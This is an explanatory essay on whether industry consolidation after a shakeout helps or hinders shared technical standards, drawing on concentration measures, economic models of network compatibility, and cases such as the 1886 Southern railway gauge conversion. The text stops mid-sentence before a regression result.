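# Does industry consolidation after a shakeout help or hinder shared technical standards?

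## What shakeouts, consolidation and shared standards are

A shakeout is a sharp fall in the number of firms in an industry after a period of growth. Firms fail, move into other businesses or sell themselves to rivals, until a few companies supply most of a market that dozens or hundreds used to share. American makers of cars, tyres, television sets and penicillin all went through one in the twentieth century. Industries that go through shakeouts often also need shared technical standards, which are published specifications that rival firms implement so that their products work together. A shakeout could make standards easier to agree on because fewer firms have to agree. But if one survivor is much larger than the others, it may earn more by keeping its products incompatible with theirs.

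The same question arises for companies that develop AI models. They run safety evaluations, which test whether a model has dangerous abilities or behaves unsafely. If every developer disclosed its methods and results under the same set of fields or headings, that reporting format would also be a shared standard. Whether developers settle on one may depend on how many there are and how unequal they are.

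### Counting firms and measuring concentration

Jovanovic and Tse (2006), in *Creative Destruction in Industries*, date a shakeout from the year the number of producers peaks to the year it settles at a lower level. Output usually keeps rising during a shakeout, as survivors and newcomers replace the capacity of the firms that leave. The American tyre industry is the standard example. Buenstorf and Klepper, in *Submarket Dynamics and Innovation*, counted 157 tyre makers in 1917, 278 at the peak in 1922, 122 in 1929 and 49 in 1950. Production grew strongly through most of the 1920s while more than half the firms disappeared.

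Consolidation is the concentration of an industry's sales or users in fewer firms, through mergers or the exit of rivals. It often accompanies a shakeout, but either can happen without much of the other. If a hundred workshops, each with a thousandth of the market, close in one year, the industry has had a shakeout, but nine-tenths of its sales have stayed with the same firms. If the two largest of ten firms merge, sales become much more concentrated, although the number of firms falls by only one.

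Concentration is the share of a market that its largest firms hold at a given time. A market can be concentrated and still have many firms. In 1931, the four leading tyre makers' combined share reached 79%, while dozens of other makers were still in business.

The usual measure of concentration is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage share of the market. A market with a single firm scores 10,000, and one with very many small firms scores close to zero. According to ProMarket (2024), the economists Albert Hirschman and Orris Herfindahl devised the index independently; Hirschman used its square root in 1945 to study trade patterns, and Herfindahl applied it to the American steel industry in his 1950 doctoral dissertation.

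The U.S. Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* explains that the index rises when there are fewer firms and when the firms differ more in size. Algebra separates the two effects. With N firms, the index equals 10,000/N, which is what N equal firms would score, plus the sum of the squared gaps between each firm's share and an equal share.

| Market | Shares (%) | Index | Part due to the number of firms | Part due to unequal size |
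|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight equal firms | 12.5 each | 1,250 | 1,250 | 0 |
| Four equal firms | 25 each | 2,500 | 2,500 | 0 |
| Four firms, one dominant | 70, 10, 10, 10 | 5,200 | 2,500 | 2,700 |

In the market with a dominant firm, the gaps from an equal 25% share are 45, −15, −15 and −15, and their squares add up to 2,700. The last column measures asymmetry, which is how unequal the remaining firms are, not how many there are. Both four-firm markets have four parties negotiating. Any firm that stays out loses access to 75% of the customers in the equal market, while in the market with a dominant firm, the leader loses access to 30% and each small firm loses access to 90%.

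A single index number can hide this. Two equal firms score 5,000, nearly the same as a market split 70, 10, 10 and 10. If two of the small firms in the second market merge, the shares become 70, 20 and 10 and the index rises to 5,400, even though the leader now faces a stronger rival and the part of the index due to unequal firm sizes has fallen to about 2,070. For questions about standards, it is safer to give the number of firms and the largest firm's share alongside the index, or instead of it where the data are thin.

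American competition authorities treat a market with an index above 1,800 as highly concentrated. Before 2023 they used a higher threshold, and under the 2010 guidelines they presumed a merger illegal only if it left the index above 2,500 and raised it by more than 200 (Congressional Research Service, 2024). They based these thresholds on the harm that mergers do to competition, without technical standards in mind.

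The number of firms counted in an industry depends on the source. Beraja and Buera (2025), in *The Life-cycle of Concentrated Industries*, compared two sources for the early American car industry. A trade register gave a peak of about 275 manufacturers, while an almanac that recorded sales gave about 55 because it left out many small firms. The peak can also be hard to date. *Abandoning Innovation in Emerging Industries*, a study from the Kenan Institute, describes industries that have a "mini shakeout" early on, then grow again to a final peak before the major contraction. Mistaking the first dip for the main shakeout would date it too early.

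### Shared standards, de facto standards and the life of a standard

A shared standard is a published specification that rival firms implement and that none of them can change alone. Firms usually write one inside a standards body, an organisation in which companies and others agree on specifications by consensus or vote. A de facto standard is a specification that most of a market uses because one firm's product prevailed. Baron and Spulber (2017), in *The Effect of Technological Change on Firm Survival and Growth*, instead class informal agreements and conventions as de facto standards, and distinguish them from formal documents that standards bodies issue under fixed procedures. For bargaining between rivals, though, who controls a specification matters more than whether it is formally documented, because a company can publish a detailed specification of its own product and rewrite it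 the next month.

Microsoft's Windows is a familiar de facto standard. Beraja and Buera put its share of personal computer operating systems at about 90% roughly a decade after the first such systems appeared. Software firms wrote programs for Windows because it had many users, and those programs attracted more users. Economists call this a network effect: a product becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it or products compatible with it. When rival products are compatible, meaning they work with each other, their users all belong to one large network. Otherwise, each firm has only its installed base, the users it already has, and the firm with the largest base has the most to offer new customers.

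A standard can succeed at one stage and fail at the next. Firms first have to agree on a text. They then have to adopt it, which means building it into products that people rely on. After that, the standard needs updating as technology changes. Four firms may sign a text that the one with 70% of the customers then ignores, which gives agreement without adoption. A dominant firm that does implement the text can spread it to most of the market at once, but can later stop updating the document while adding features of its own. Consolidation might therefore help at one stage and hurt at another, which a single date for the standard's arrival would not show.

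Standards need substantial upkeep. Baron and Spulber report that half of all standards are revised or withdrawn within 15 years of release, and the International Organization for Standardization reviews each of its own at least every five years. Baron and Spulber's database holds 797,711 documents from 615 standards bodies. Counting such documents measures agreement and some of the upkeep, but measuring adoption requires looking at products.

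### Why shakeouts happen

Researchers disagree about what causes shakeouts. This matters because, if a standard can bring on a shakeout, finding the two together is no evidence that consolidation helps standards.

The theory of shakeouts that gives standards the largest role comes from *Innovation, competition and industry structure* (Utterback and Suarez, 1993). In a young industry, buyers and producers experiment with different versions of a product and ways of building it. Few firms will pay for specialised machinery while the design may change next year, and newcomers can enter with a novel variant. Eventually one configuration, the dominant design, wins most of the market. Firms then shift their effort from the product to scale, cost and management, which favours larger firms, and those that cannot adapt fail. Buenstorf and Klepper describe a dominant design as a de facto standard. It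 is looser than a shared standard because firms copy an arrangement of parts that no document needs to define.

Murmann and Frenken (2006), reviewing research on dominant designs, identify the shift from product to process innovation as a central idea in that research, so the timing of the shift is a fair test of the theory. Buenstorf and Klepper applied this test to some 12,600 American tyre patents issued between 1901 and 1930. They considered the balloon tyre of 1923, a wide, low-pressure tyre introduced just as the shakeout began, as the candidate for the dominant design. But tyre makers' patents on processes and machinery had been rising since 1910 and had overtaken their product patents by 1915, years too early for the balloon tyre to have caused the shift. One could still argue for an earlier dominant design, but would then have to explain the long delay before firms began to leave.

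In *The Life-Cycle of a Competitive Industry*, Jovanovic and MacDonald (1994) attribute shakeouts mainly to an invention that most firms cannot match. In their model, one invention starts the industry, and a later "refinement" raises the size at which a firm works best. Many new firms enter in the hope of mastering the refinement. Those that master it expand, their extra output lowers the price, and the others leave. For tyres, they identify the refinement as the Banbury mixer of 1916, which mixed rubber with chemicals.

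The patents also fit poorly with the idea that difficulty adopting the Banbury mixer determined which tyre makers survived. If it had, tyre makers should have been patenting related inventions in the early 1920s. Buenstorf and Klepper found 17 patents that mentioned Banbury, but Fernley Banbury was the inventor on 15 of them. His employer sold the machine to tyre companies and helped them install it, which left buyers with little to invent. A broader search for rubber-mixing patents found only six granted to tyre makers before 1925.

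In Steven Klepper's explanation, a shakeout can happen without any single triggering event because research benefits big firms more. If research cuts the cost of making a tyre by one cent, it saves $10,000 a year for a firm that makes a million tyres and $100 for a firm that makes ten thousand, yet the research costs both the same. In the model, a firm with output Q and research productivity a spends an amount r on research, which cuts its unit cost by a·g(r), where g has diminishing returns. The firm maximises profit by spending until a·g′(r)·Q = 1, the point where the last dollar of research saves exactly one dollar. A larger Q means a larger r, so big firms do more research, earn wider margins and grow further. The price falls until entry is no longer profitable, and then the latest and least capable entrants start to leave. Early entrants have an advantage because they have had more time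 to grow.

Klepper and Simons (1997), in *Technological Extinctions of Industrial Firms*, compared the theories with the histories of cars, tyres, televisions and penicillin. According to AcaWiki's summary of the article, early entrants generally came to dominate all four products, the leading firms dominated innovation, and individual inventions rarely stood out from the general advance. These patterns favour cumulative advantage over any single breakthrough as an explanation. However, none of the theories accounts for every pattern. Product innovation began to decline at about the start of the shakeout in cars and tyres, but rose after it in televisions and penicillin.

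Klepper's original model also does not easily explain the tyre industry's surge of entry just before the collapse, when 249 firms entered between 1917 and 1922. To explain it, he and Buenstorf added a new type of product to the model. In the tyre industry this was the cord tyre, whose carcass of parallel threads lasted longer than woven fabric. It accounted for a tenth of sales in 1917, nearly half of production by 1922 and almost everything by 1925. Some established firms held back because its prospects were uncertain, which let newcomers in. Among 162 tyre makers active in 1920, those already producing cord tyres later had an annual exit rate 52% lower than the rest. This is good evidence that the cord tyre mattered to survival, but weaker evidence for the whole theory, because Klepper and Buenstorf extended the model to fit an industry whose history they knew.

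Argyres, Bigelow and Nickerson (2015), in *Dominant designs, innovation shocks, and the follower's dilemma*, start from a product that sells far better than anyone expected, such as Ford's Model T. Rivals have to decide whether to reposition themselves in response, and their choice depends on how costly the change is for them compared with others. In this account, firms often begin leaving at a higher rate long before a dominant design emerges, and the design may be a result of the shock.

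Some explanations do not involve a contest over technology. Carree and Thurik (2000), in *The Life Cycle of the U.S. Tire Industry*, attribute the pattern to learning by doing, which gradually lowers costs and reduces profit margins across the industry. Jovanovic and Tse argue that firms tend to leave when their equipment needs replacing, and show that U.S. airlines nearing exit flew planes averaging 17 years old, compared with about 10 for the survivors. They also point to merger waves that followed deregulation in airlines and banking.

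### Which came first

These theories differ on when a standard emerges. If Utterback and Suarez are right, a standard, or something close to one, comes first and firms exit afterward. If Klepper is right, some firms' research advantages drive others out whether or not a standard exists, and the survivors then negotiate one or accept the one that the largest firm's product has established. A new technology could also make old firms and old specifications obsolete together, in which case consolidation and standards would change at the same time without either affecting the other.

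Baron and Spulber have the broadest data on this last possibility. They grouped American firms by founding year and standards by publication year, and found that firms die faster when standards of the same vintage are being withdrawn. When the withdrawal rate is one percentage point higher, the rate of firm deaths is about 0.17 points higher, after allowing for age and for conditions common to all firms in a given year. In some estimates, firm deaths are also associated with withdrawals in earlier years, but they are not associated with withdrawals in later years. Baron and Spulber think technological change drives both withdrawals and firm deaths, but they say they cannot rule out that standards and firms affect each other directly. Their data cover the whole economy by age group and do not match firms to the standards they used. The data also concern the retirement of old standards, not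 how rivals agree on new ones.

According to *Technology-Driven Market Concentration through Idea Allocation*, a US Census Bureau working paper, market concentration falls when revolutionary technologies arrive. A breakthrough could therefore bring many new firms and a need for new standards at the same time, making it look as though having many firms produces standards.

The order of events is easy to misread, though it is the obvious evidence to look for. Suppose firms open talks on a standard in 1990, publish it in 1995 and have it in most products by 2000, while the number of firms falls from 1993 to 1998. The standard came before the shakeout if dated from the first talks, during it if dated from publication, and after it if dated from widespread use. A firm that expects a standard can also sell up before the standard is published.

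Records of individual firms are more useful. If a standard caused the exits, firms that could implement it cheaply should have outlived others of the same size and age, much as cord-tyre producers outlived the makers of fabric tyres. If consolidation caused the standard, a proposal should have stalled in negotiations while there were many firms and passed once particular opponents had gone. The best evidence would come from changes that began outside the industry. Deregulation that sets off mergers reduces the number of firms for reasons unrelated to technology, so researchers can check whether agreement follows. They can also check whether firms leave after a government imposes a standard.

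Most of what is known about shakeouts and standards comes from a handful of industry histories with no control group. Researchers tend to choose industries where something dramatic happened. Klepper and Simons picked four with sharp shakeouts. Li (2024), in *Industry Shakeouts after an Innovation Breakthrough*, searched for surges of entry across the American economy and found that shakeouts are the exception. Researchers may rarely write histories of industries that agreed on a standard and stayed crowded, or of industries that consolidated and never agreed on one.

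Older industries also tend to have both fewer firms and more standards, so the two would be correlated even if neither affected the other. With only five or six cases that differ in technology, regulation, number of firms and size of the leader, several explanations will fit equally well, and no average effect can be estimated. A single case can still refute a sweeping claim. If one industry agreed on a standard while dozens of firms were competing, then agreement does not require a shakeout, though that case doesn't show how often crowded industries agree.

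## What economic models predict

The argument that consolidation helps standards is that fewer firms have to agree. When rivals link their networks through separate contracts, each pair of firms has to negotiate. A group of n firms contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so eight firms have 28 pairs and three firms have 3. In a standards body, the firms negotiate one text, but any of them may object. If the rules require unanimity and each firm has an independent 90% chance of accepting a proposal, the proposal passes 43% of the time with eight firms and 73% of the time with three.

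This calculation assumes that every firm is equally willing to agree, but a firm's willingness depends on how compatibility would affect its lead over rivals. Suppose two firms have 100 users between them and buyers prefer a bigger network. If each firm has 50 users, compatibility doubles both networks and neither firm gains on the other. If one has 80 and the other 20, compatibility makes the larger firm's network a quarter bigger and the smaller firm's five times as big, so the larger firm loses the advantage its 60 extra users gave it with buyers.

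### Network effects in formal terms

*Coordination and Lock-In*, a review of the theory by Farrell and Klemperer (2006), distinguishes two kinds of network effect. Direct effects arise between users, as with telephones and languages. Indirect effects work through the other side of a market, as with Windows and the programs that software firms wrote for it.

Both kinds of network effect make expectations matter, because people join a network they expect to succeed, and their joining makes it succeed. Two incompatible networks can compete on fairly even terms for a while, until one gains a small lead that attracts more users and so keeps growing. Economists call this tipping. It makes incompatibility attractive to a firm that expects to win, and Farrell and Klemperer conclude that firms, especially dominant ones, probably seek incompatibility more often than is good for society.

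### Two firms that can choose compatibility

Chen, Doraszelski and Harrington (2009), in *Avoiding market dominance*, modelled two firms that decide in every period whether to make their products compatible, and then set prices. One new buyer arrives each period and can buy from either firm or from neither. The value of firm i's product to that buyer is

v_i + θ · g(b_i + λ · Σ d_ij · d_ji · b_j) − p_i + ε_i

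The symbols have the following meanings:

- v_i is the quality of the product apart from its network. It is the same for both firms.
- b_i is firm i's installed base, and b_j is the installed base of a rival, firm j.
- d_ij equals 1 if firm i proposes compatibility with firm j and 0 if it does not. d_ji is firm j's choice about firm i.
- λ is the weight that a compatible rival's users carry, from 0 (they add nothing) to 1 (they count as much as the firm's own).
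- Σ adds up the users of all compatible rivals. With two firms there is only one rival to add.
- g converts the number of users into value. In the main version it rises in a straight line up to 15 users and then stays flat.
- θ is the strength of the network effect.
- p_i is the price.
- ε_i is the buyer's personal taste for the product, which the firms cannot observe.

In the model, two firms' products are compatible only if both firms propose compatibility, so either can veto it. Neither can pay the other to agree.

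Some numbers show when a firm would use its veto. Let θ be 3 and λ be 1, and hold both prices at 1.5. The model's formula for the buyer's choice then gives these chances of a sale:

| Installed bases | Products | Smaller firm sells | Larger firm sells | Neither sells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 and 9 | Incompatible | 28% | 41% | 31% |
| 7 and 9 | Compatible | 45% | 45% | 10% |
| 3 and 11 | Incompatible | 12% | 59% | 29% |
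| 3 and 11 | Compatible | 44% | 44% | 12% |

When the two firms' installed bases are close in size, both gain from compatibility because it attracts buyers who would otherwise have bought nothing. Chen and colleagues call this the market expansion effect. When the bases are far apart, compatibility lowers the larger firm's chance of a sale from 59% to 44%. The larger firm still benefits from the bigger market, but it loses more by giving up its advantage over the rival (the "business gift" effect). The pattern holds in the full model, where prices also adjust. Firms with similar installed bases choose compatibility, but the larger firm refuses once the gap is wide enough. The smaller firm almost always wants compatibility, so in practice the larger one decides.

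The market expansion effect depends on there being people who have not yet bought. Chen and colleagues also ran the model with a market of fixed size, in which every buyer takes one product or the other. In that version, the larger firm never agreed to compatibility, and the products could be compatible only when the two bases were identical. This suggests that two unequal firms could agree on a standard while their market is growing but fail to agree once nearly everyone who wants the product has it.

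In the model, the smaller firm can preserve compatibility by cutting its price. Otherwise, chance would eventually push even two identical firms apart in size, and compatibility might be temporary. In one set of results, a firm with 4 users charges 1.3 when the larger firm has 9 and 1.0 when it has 10, the widest gap at which the larger firm still accepts compatibility. When the larger firm reaches 11 users and refuses, the smaller firm's price falls to −0.1, so it is paying people to take its product. Each sale it makes narrows the gap and may bring the larger firm back to the point where it prefers compatibility. The larger firm does not compete hard to prevent this, because near that point it is almost indifferent between compatibility and incompatibility. But if the gap grows very wide, the smaller firm stops trying to close it, raises its price and settles for a small share.

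Whether the price cuts work depends on the strength of the network effect (θ) and on how fast customers turn over. With θ at 3 and moderate turnover, the most common long-run outcome was 15 users for one firm and 1 for the other if compatibility was impossible, but 8 each if the firms were free to choose it. With slightly lower turnover, products were compatible 96% of the time when θ was 1 and never when θ was 3, because a lead lasted long enough to justify competing for it. With high turnover, compatibility instead rose from 68% of the time to 83% as θ went from 1 to 4. A stronger network effect meant the smaller firm would lose more if compatibility ended, so it cut its price sooner and kept the two customer bases closer in size.

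In this model, compatibility depends on firms being similar in size, but it also helps keep them similar, so an industry history in which equal firms share a standard does not show which caused the other. Economides and Flyer (1997), in *Compatibility and Market Structure for Network Goods*, found a related pattern in their own model, where firms with the same production technology often ended up with extremely unequal sales and profits. Chen and colleagues also found that firms starting with no customers would earn most if compatibility were compulsory, because each firm's product would be worth more and neither would need to sell at a loss to win dominance. Firms may therefore find it easiest to commit to a standard before anyone knows which of them will survive.

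The model's assumptions limit these results. Buyers consider only current network sizes and don't try to predict which firm will win. Firms can switch compatibility on and off for free, whereas redesigning a real product costs money. Chen and colleagues expect that, across a range of intermediate gaps in size, this cost would keep compatible products compatible and incompatible products incompatible. Because the model has only two firms, it isolates the effect of unequal size but cannot show the effect of having fewer firms.

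### Four networks, and a merger of two

Crémer, Rey and Tirole (2000) developed a model with more firms out of work on a merger case. *Connectivity in the Commercial Internet* studies internet backbones, the companies that carry traffic over long distances and exchange it with one another. In the working-paper version (1999), they disclosed that they had advised GTE, a rival backbone owner, on the merger of WorldCom and MCI, and that GTE had let them reuse the work. They added that the views were their own. Anyone can check their algebra, but the link to GTE is a reason to look closely at their assumptions, especially that contracts prevent existing customers from leaving.

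In the model each backbone has locked-in customers and competes for new ones. The quality of its service is

w · (own customers + k · rival's customers)

where w is the value a customer places on being able to reach others, and k is the quality of the link between the networks, from 0 for no connection to 1 for a perfect one. Each firm chooses how good to make its side of the link, and the worse side determines k. As in the model of Chen and colleagues, the less willing firm decides.

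A worse link between two backbones makes the larger one's service less useful, so it loses some new customers, but it gains others from its rival, whose customers depend more on the link. This gain grows with the gap in locked-in customers, so beyond some threshold the larger backbone prefers no connection at all. Suppose there are as many locked-in customers as potential new ones, the new ones value basic access at anything from 0 to 1, connecting each one costs 0.6, and maintaining the link costs nothing. The formulas then put the threshold at about 67% of locked-in customers when w, the strength of the network effect, is 0.2, and about 59% when w is 0.4. The larger firm therefore breaks the connection at a smaller lead when the network effect is stronger.

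Crémer and colleagues then considered four backbones of equal size. If one degrades its link to a second, both lose access to a quarter of the locked-in customers, so neither gains an advantage over the other. The third and fourth backbones still reach everyone and now offer a better service than the first two, so no backbone has a reason to degrade a link.

If two of the four merge, the market has one firm with half the locked-in customers and two rivals with a quarter each. The merged firm can keep both links, cut both, or cut one. Its choice determines what share of the locked-in customers each network can reach:

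| Merged firm's choice | Merged firm reaches | Rival A reaches | Rival B reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep both links | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Cut both links | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Cut the link to B only | 75% | 100% | 50% |

The merged firm does not profit from cutting its links to both rivals. The rivals stay connected to each other and together have as many locked-in customers as the merged firm, so it gains no advantage over them and everyone's service gets worse. Cutting the link to only one rival, B, can be profitable because B's service becomes much worse than the merged firm's. Crémer and colleagues call this targeted degradation.

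The merged firm's gain from cutting off B can be small. If w is again 0.4 and the connection cost 0.6, and there are 80% as many locked-in customers as potential new ones, cutting off B raises the merged firm's profit from new customers by about 8%. B wins no new customers, and A, the only network that still reaches everyone, more than doubles its profit. If there were as many locked-in customers as potential new ones, the merged firm would gain nothing. So in this model, a firm with half the market may profit from isolating one rival, but only for some of the possible parameter values.

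The strategy would also fail if A relayed traffic between B and the merged firm. Crémer and colleagues argue that A would refuse. The merged firm could give its link to A just enough capacity for A's own traffic, so relayed traffic would clog it. A also earns more as the only fully connected network. A could become the next target, but in a two-period example with short-sighted firms, it gains so many customers in the first period that cutting it off in the second is no longer profitable.

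### Replies to the merger model

Malueg and Schwartz (2006), in *Compatibility Incentives of a Large Network Facing Multiple Rivals*, extended the analysis to a leader facing any number of smaller firms that remain compatible with each other. Because the smaller firms compete to sell access to their shared network, it adds customers faster than a single firm of the same total size would. Buyers anticipate this growth, so if the leader chooses incompatibility, the market can tip to the smaller firms, however large the leader's initial share.

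In the merger example with w at 0.4, the merged firm would win no new customers if it cut off both rivals, even though it started with half of the existing ones. This is because the two rivals would compete with each other to expand, and each customer that one of them added would also make the other's service more valuable.

Malueg and Schwartz found that the largest firm prefers incompatibility with all its rivals only if its market share exceeds 50%. In an earlier version, *Interconnection Incentives of a Large Network* (2001), they applied the model to the internet and judged that degradation was unlikely to be profitable unless the largest network had significantly more than half of existing customers. This is consistent with the case of targeted degradation, where a leader with exactly half the market cuts off only one rival and stays connected to the other. Small firms can therefore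 protect themselves if they stay compatible with one another and none of them accepts a better deal from the leader.

In a working paper on competition between internet backbones, the economist Nicholas Economides disputed this description of the market. The internet's protocols were public, new companies could enter easily, and networks could expand very fast. Internet service providers could buy connections from several backbones at once, and large websites could buy from several providers, a practice called multihoming. A customer connected to both sides of a broken link would hardly notice the break. Economides argued that a backbone would be very unlikely to profit from degrading its connections in these conditions.

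Crémer and colleagues had already considered multihoming and reached the opposite conclusion. If some existing customers already use both networks, the leader loses fewer sales by breaking the link and keeps the same quality advantage over the rival for new customers, so it has more reason to degrade the link. Customers could also respond to a broken link by buying a second connection, but each network charges roughly what access to its exclusive customers is worth. A second connection to the leader is more useful than one to the small network, but also more expensive. The small network's customers are the most willing to pay for a second connection, which they would buy from the leader.

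That argument works best when customers are slow to switch and rivals are slow to add capacity. It assumes a large group of customers who cannot leave, whereas Economides assumes a market in which a new or small network can quickly grow to replace a degraded one. Contract length, switching costs and the time a rival needs to add capacity determine which account fits a given industry, and researchers can measure all three.

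### Committees and market races

The models so far concern whether firms want compatibility, but firms that all want it may still disagree about whose specification to use. *Coordination through Committees and Markets* (Farrell and Saloner, 1988) compares two ways of choosing one. In a committee, the firms negotiate before any of them makes an irreversible choice. In a market race, each firm can commit to its own technology without consulting the others and hope that they follow. The race produces a standard if one firm moves first, but fails if two firms commit to different technologies at the same time.

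A simplified version with made-up numbers shows the trade-off. Two firms each propose a standard. A firm gets 3 if both adopt its proposal, 2 if both adopt the rival's, and nothing if they adopt incompatible standards. Each round of delay reduces the value of any agreement by 10%.

In the race, each firm either commits or waits. If the rival commits with probability p, committing is worth 3(1 − p) on average. Waiting is worth 2p + 0.9(1 − p)V, where V is the value of still being in the race in the next round. When neither firm has an advantage, each commits with the probability that makes the two options equally good, about 0.42. In the committee, each firm holds out or concedes, and if both concede they toss a coin. The same reasoning gives each firm a 19% chance of conceding in any round.

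The table compares these results with a case in which each firm cares more about winning, so that its own standard is worth 4 and the rival's is worth 1:

| Value of own and rival's standard | Method | Chance of a common standard | Average number of rounds | Value to each firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 2 | Market race | 74% | 1.5 | 1.75 |
| 3 and 2 | Committee | 100% | 2.9 | 2.09 |
| 4 and 1 | Market race | 39% | 1.1 | 0.97 |
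| 4 and 1 | Committee | 100% | 14.8 | 1.05 |

In Farrell and Saloner's model, a committee is slower than firms acting alone, but the firms do better with it even after accounting for the delay. A mixed system, in which firms negotiate but can still commit on their own, works better than a committee alone. A firm that ships a product before the standards body has finished may be trying to get around the committee, but the early launch can also end a deadlock that would have lasted for years.

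The example also shows how sensitive delay is to vested interests. Moving one unit of value from the loser to the winner leaves the total gain from agreement unchanged, yet the committee takes five times as long to agree. *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2011) models this kind of contest, which economists call a war of attrition. In the model, delay helps select better proposals when only their sponsors can observe their quality, but choosing one at random immediately is sometimes better than waiting. A neutral participant who can break deadlocks may improve on both approaches, even without knowing which proposal is best.

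*Choosing the Rules for Formal Standardization* (Farrell, 1996) considered other ways to shorten the process, including different voting rules, changes to intellectual property policy and starting work on a standard early. Starting early is the most relevant of these to a shakeout. Firms that have not yet built factories, written software or signed up customers around a specification have less to lose if the committee picks another one.

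Consolidation could speed up a standards committee if the firms that leave had sponsored competing proposals, since fewer proposals would remain. It could also slow the committee down if each surviving firm has absorbed customers who rely on its technology, since each then has more to lose by conceding. If one firm becomes large enough to prefer having no common standard to accepting a rival's, delay does not hurt it, and it can attend every meeting without intending to agree.

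### Fewer firms compared with more unequal firms

The merger model can separate the effect of the number of firms from the effect of their relative sizes. Four equal backbones can become three in two ways. If one closes and its customers spread evenly among the others, each survivor has a third of the market. A survivor that degraded its link to one rival would gain nothing on that rival and fall behind the other, so the reasoning that protected the links among four equal firms still applies. If two of the four merge instead, the shares are 50%, 25% and 25%, and cutting off one rival can be profitable. Both markets have three firms and three pairs of firms to reconcile, and their scores on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index are fairly close, at about 3,333 and 3,750.

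The effect of the number of firms alone is less clear. In their 2001 paper, Malueg and Schwartz found that, for a leader with a given share, more rivals make incompatibility more likely to tip the market away from the leader, which should discourage it from ending compatibility. In the 2006 version, they describe the overall effect of the number of rivals on the leader's choice as ambiguous, but find that a larger share clearly makes the leader more likely to prefer incompatibility. Chen and colleagues suspect that a third firm might make some agreements possible. Two firms in a saturated market can win customers only from each other, but if there were a third, two could become compatible and win customers from it.

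Having many firms can also increase the need for a standard. In *Oligopoly with network effects*, Amir, Evstigneev and Gama compared industries of equal firms in which each firm has its own incompatible network with industries in which all firms share one. Each additional firm makes the industry less likely to get started if the networks are incompatible, and more likely if the firms share one. Firms in a crowded industry without a standard therefore have a strong collective reason to adopt one, although more of them have to agree. A shakeout makes agreement easier to organise but also reduces the pressure to agree, since each survivor's own network may now be big enough to sustain itself.

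A shared standard can be stable even when one prominent firm stays out. *Standards Coalitions Formation and Market Structure in Network Industries* (Economides and Skrzypacz, 2003) models firms that choose which group of compatible firms to join and then compete for sales. Joining a group gives a firm access to the group's whole network but exposes it to closer competition from the other members. When network effects are very strong, all firms join a single group. When they are slightly weaker, one firm stays outside and all the others join together. When they are very weak, no two firms are compatible. The number of firms that sign on to a standard is therefore an incomplete measure of agreement, because a single holdout could have 5% of the market or 60%.

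Strong network effects lead to full compatibility in this model but can rule it out in the model of Chen and colleagues. Here, a firm that stays outside a large group loses the chance to share its network, and that loss grows as the network effect gets stronger. In Chen and colleagues' model, a firm with a lasting lead over a single rival gains more by refusing compatibility, because a stronger network effect makes the lead more valuable. To predict whether an industry's firms will agree, one therefore has to know whether any firm has a large lead and how long that lead is likely to last, as well as how strong the network effects are.

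### Assumptions that drive the results

Three assumptions account for most of the leader's power to block a standard. One is that firms cannot pay each other to agree. Without payments, a leader that would lose 10 from compatibility vetoes it even if its rival would gain 30. Chen and colleagues rule out payments partly because competition authorities may forbid them, since firms could use them to collude. Crémer and colleagues allowed the smaller firm to compensate the larger one, in money or by bearing more than its share of the cost of linking their networks. The firms then agreed on a link at least as good as the one the leader would have chosen alone. But the link's quality still fell as the gap in size between the firms grew, because a poor link between unequal networks weakens competition and so raises the firms' combined profits.

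The leader's veto also depends on compatibility requiring both firms' consent. This is realistic for a physical connection between networks, where each company controls its own equipment, but less so for a file format or published interface that a rival can copy, or where customers can buy a converter. If a small firm can make its product compatible without permission, the leader has to keep changing its own product or go to court to stop it, and both cost money. In the models, consent is also a single decision, whereas a firm in a standards body can accept a text and then implement it badly or late. In the backbone model, this would correspond to signing the agreement and choosing a low k.

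Finally, the models assume that buyers care how many other people use a product or a compatible one. If θ is zero in the model of Chen and colleagues, the sizes of the installed bases don't affect the buyer's decision. Compatibility then neither helps a smaller rival nor attracts new buyers. Network effects would give the leader no reason to block a standard, but they would also give no firm a commercial reason to spend money on one. For standards with weak network effects, such as a common format for publishing test results, agreement would depend on factors outside these models: what the standard costs to follow, what it would reveal about the firm, and whether customers or governments demand it.

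## Studies of railways, cars and hospital records

Researchers cannot merge companies at random to see whether the survivors agree on a standard, so they test these models on historical cases that allow a comparison. The best measured case is a railway cartel that changed the width of its tracks in two days. American car makers and hospital software companies provide weaker evidence, but they cover situations that the railway case does not. The car industry shrank to a few firms, and hospital software sellers dominate some regions but not others.

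### The Southern railways change gauge

On 31 May and 1 June 1886, work crews across the American South moved one rail of each track three inches inwards, along 13,000 miles of line. The gauge (the distance between the rails) had been 5 feet in the South and 4 feet 8½ inches almost everywhere else in the country. The South's new gauge of 4 feet 9 inches was close enough for the same trains to run on both. Gross (2019), in *Collusive Investments in Technological Compatibility*, used the records of the cartel that organised the work to measure what happened to freight.

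Before the change, most freight cars entering the South had to stop while a steam hoist lifted them and workers swapped the undercarriage for one of the other width. One railway, the Cincinnati, New Orleans & Texas Pacific, spent $33,355 on this in 1885, or 21% of its net income, not counting the extra engines and crews or the business it lost through delays.

The cartel was the Southern Railway & Steamship Association, which nearly all the region's major carriers had joined after a series of price wars. From 1875 it set prices and gave each carrier a fixed share of the traffic on each route. A carrier that exceeded its share had to hand over the extra revenue, less an allowance for the cost of carrying the freight. Members paid a fifth of their revenue in advance so that none could refuse to settle. If a carrier undercut the agreed prices, the cartel cut its own prices to ruinous levels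 until the carrier gave in. It also denied through traffic to railways that stayed outside.

The cartel's members agreed to convert at their annual convention in July 1885, and settled the date and the exact gauge the following February. Two lines outside the cartel, the Illinois Central and the Mobile & Ohio, had already converted in 1881 and 1885, which put pressure on their competitors. The members converted less than a year after agreeing to, and the share of Southern track that standard trains could use rose from 29% in 1885 to 92% in 1887.

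Gross measured the effect on freight by comparing railways with steamships on 52 routes from four Northern ports to 13 Southern destinations, over three years before the conversion and four years after it. Steamships carried goods around the break in gauge to a Southern port, where local railways took them inland, so the conversion did not change how they operated. Gross also compared short routes with long ones, because short routes should have gained more from no longer having to swap undercarriages. Each swap cost the same however far a car was going, so it made up more of the total cost of a short trip.

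| Routes | Average distance | Railways' share of freight before | Railways' share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest quarter | 589 miles | 40% | 56% |
| Longest quarter | 978 miles | 23% | 19% |

A regression on all 52 routes, which allows for fixed differences between them, gives the change in the logarithm of the ratio of rail to steamship traffic as

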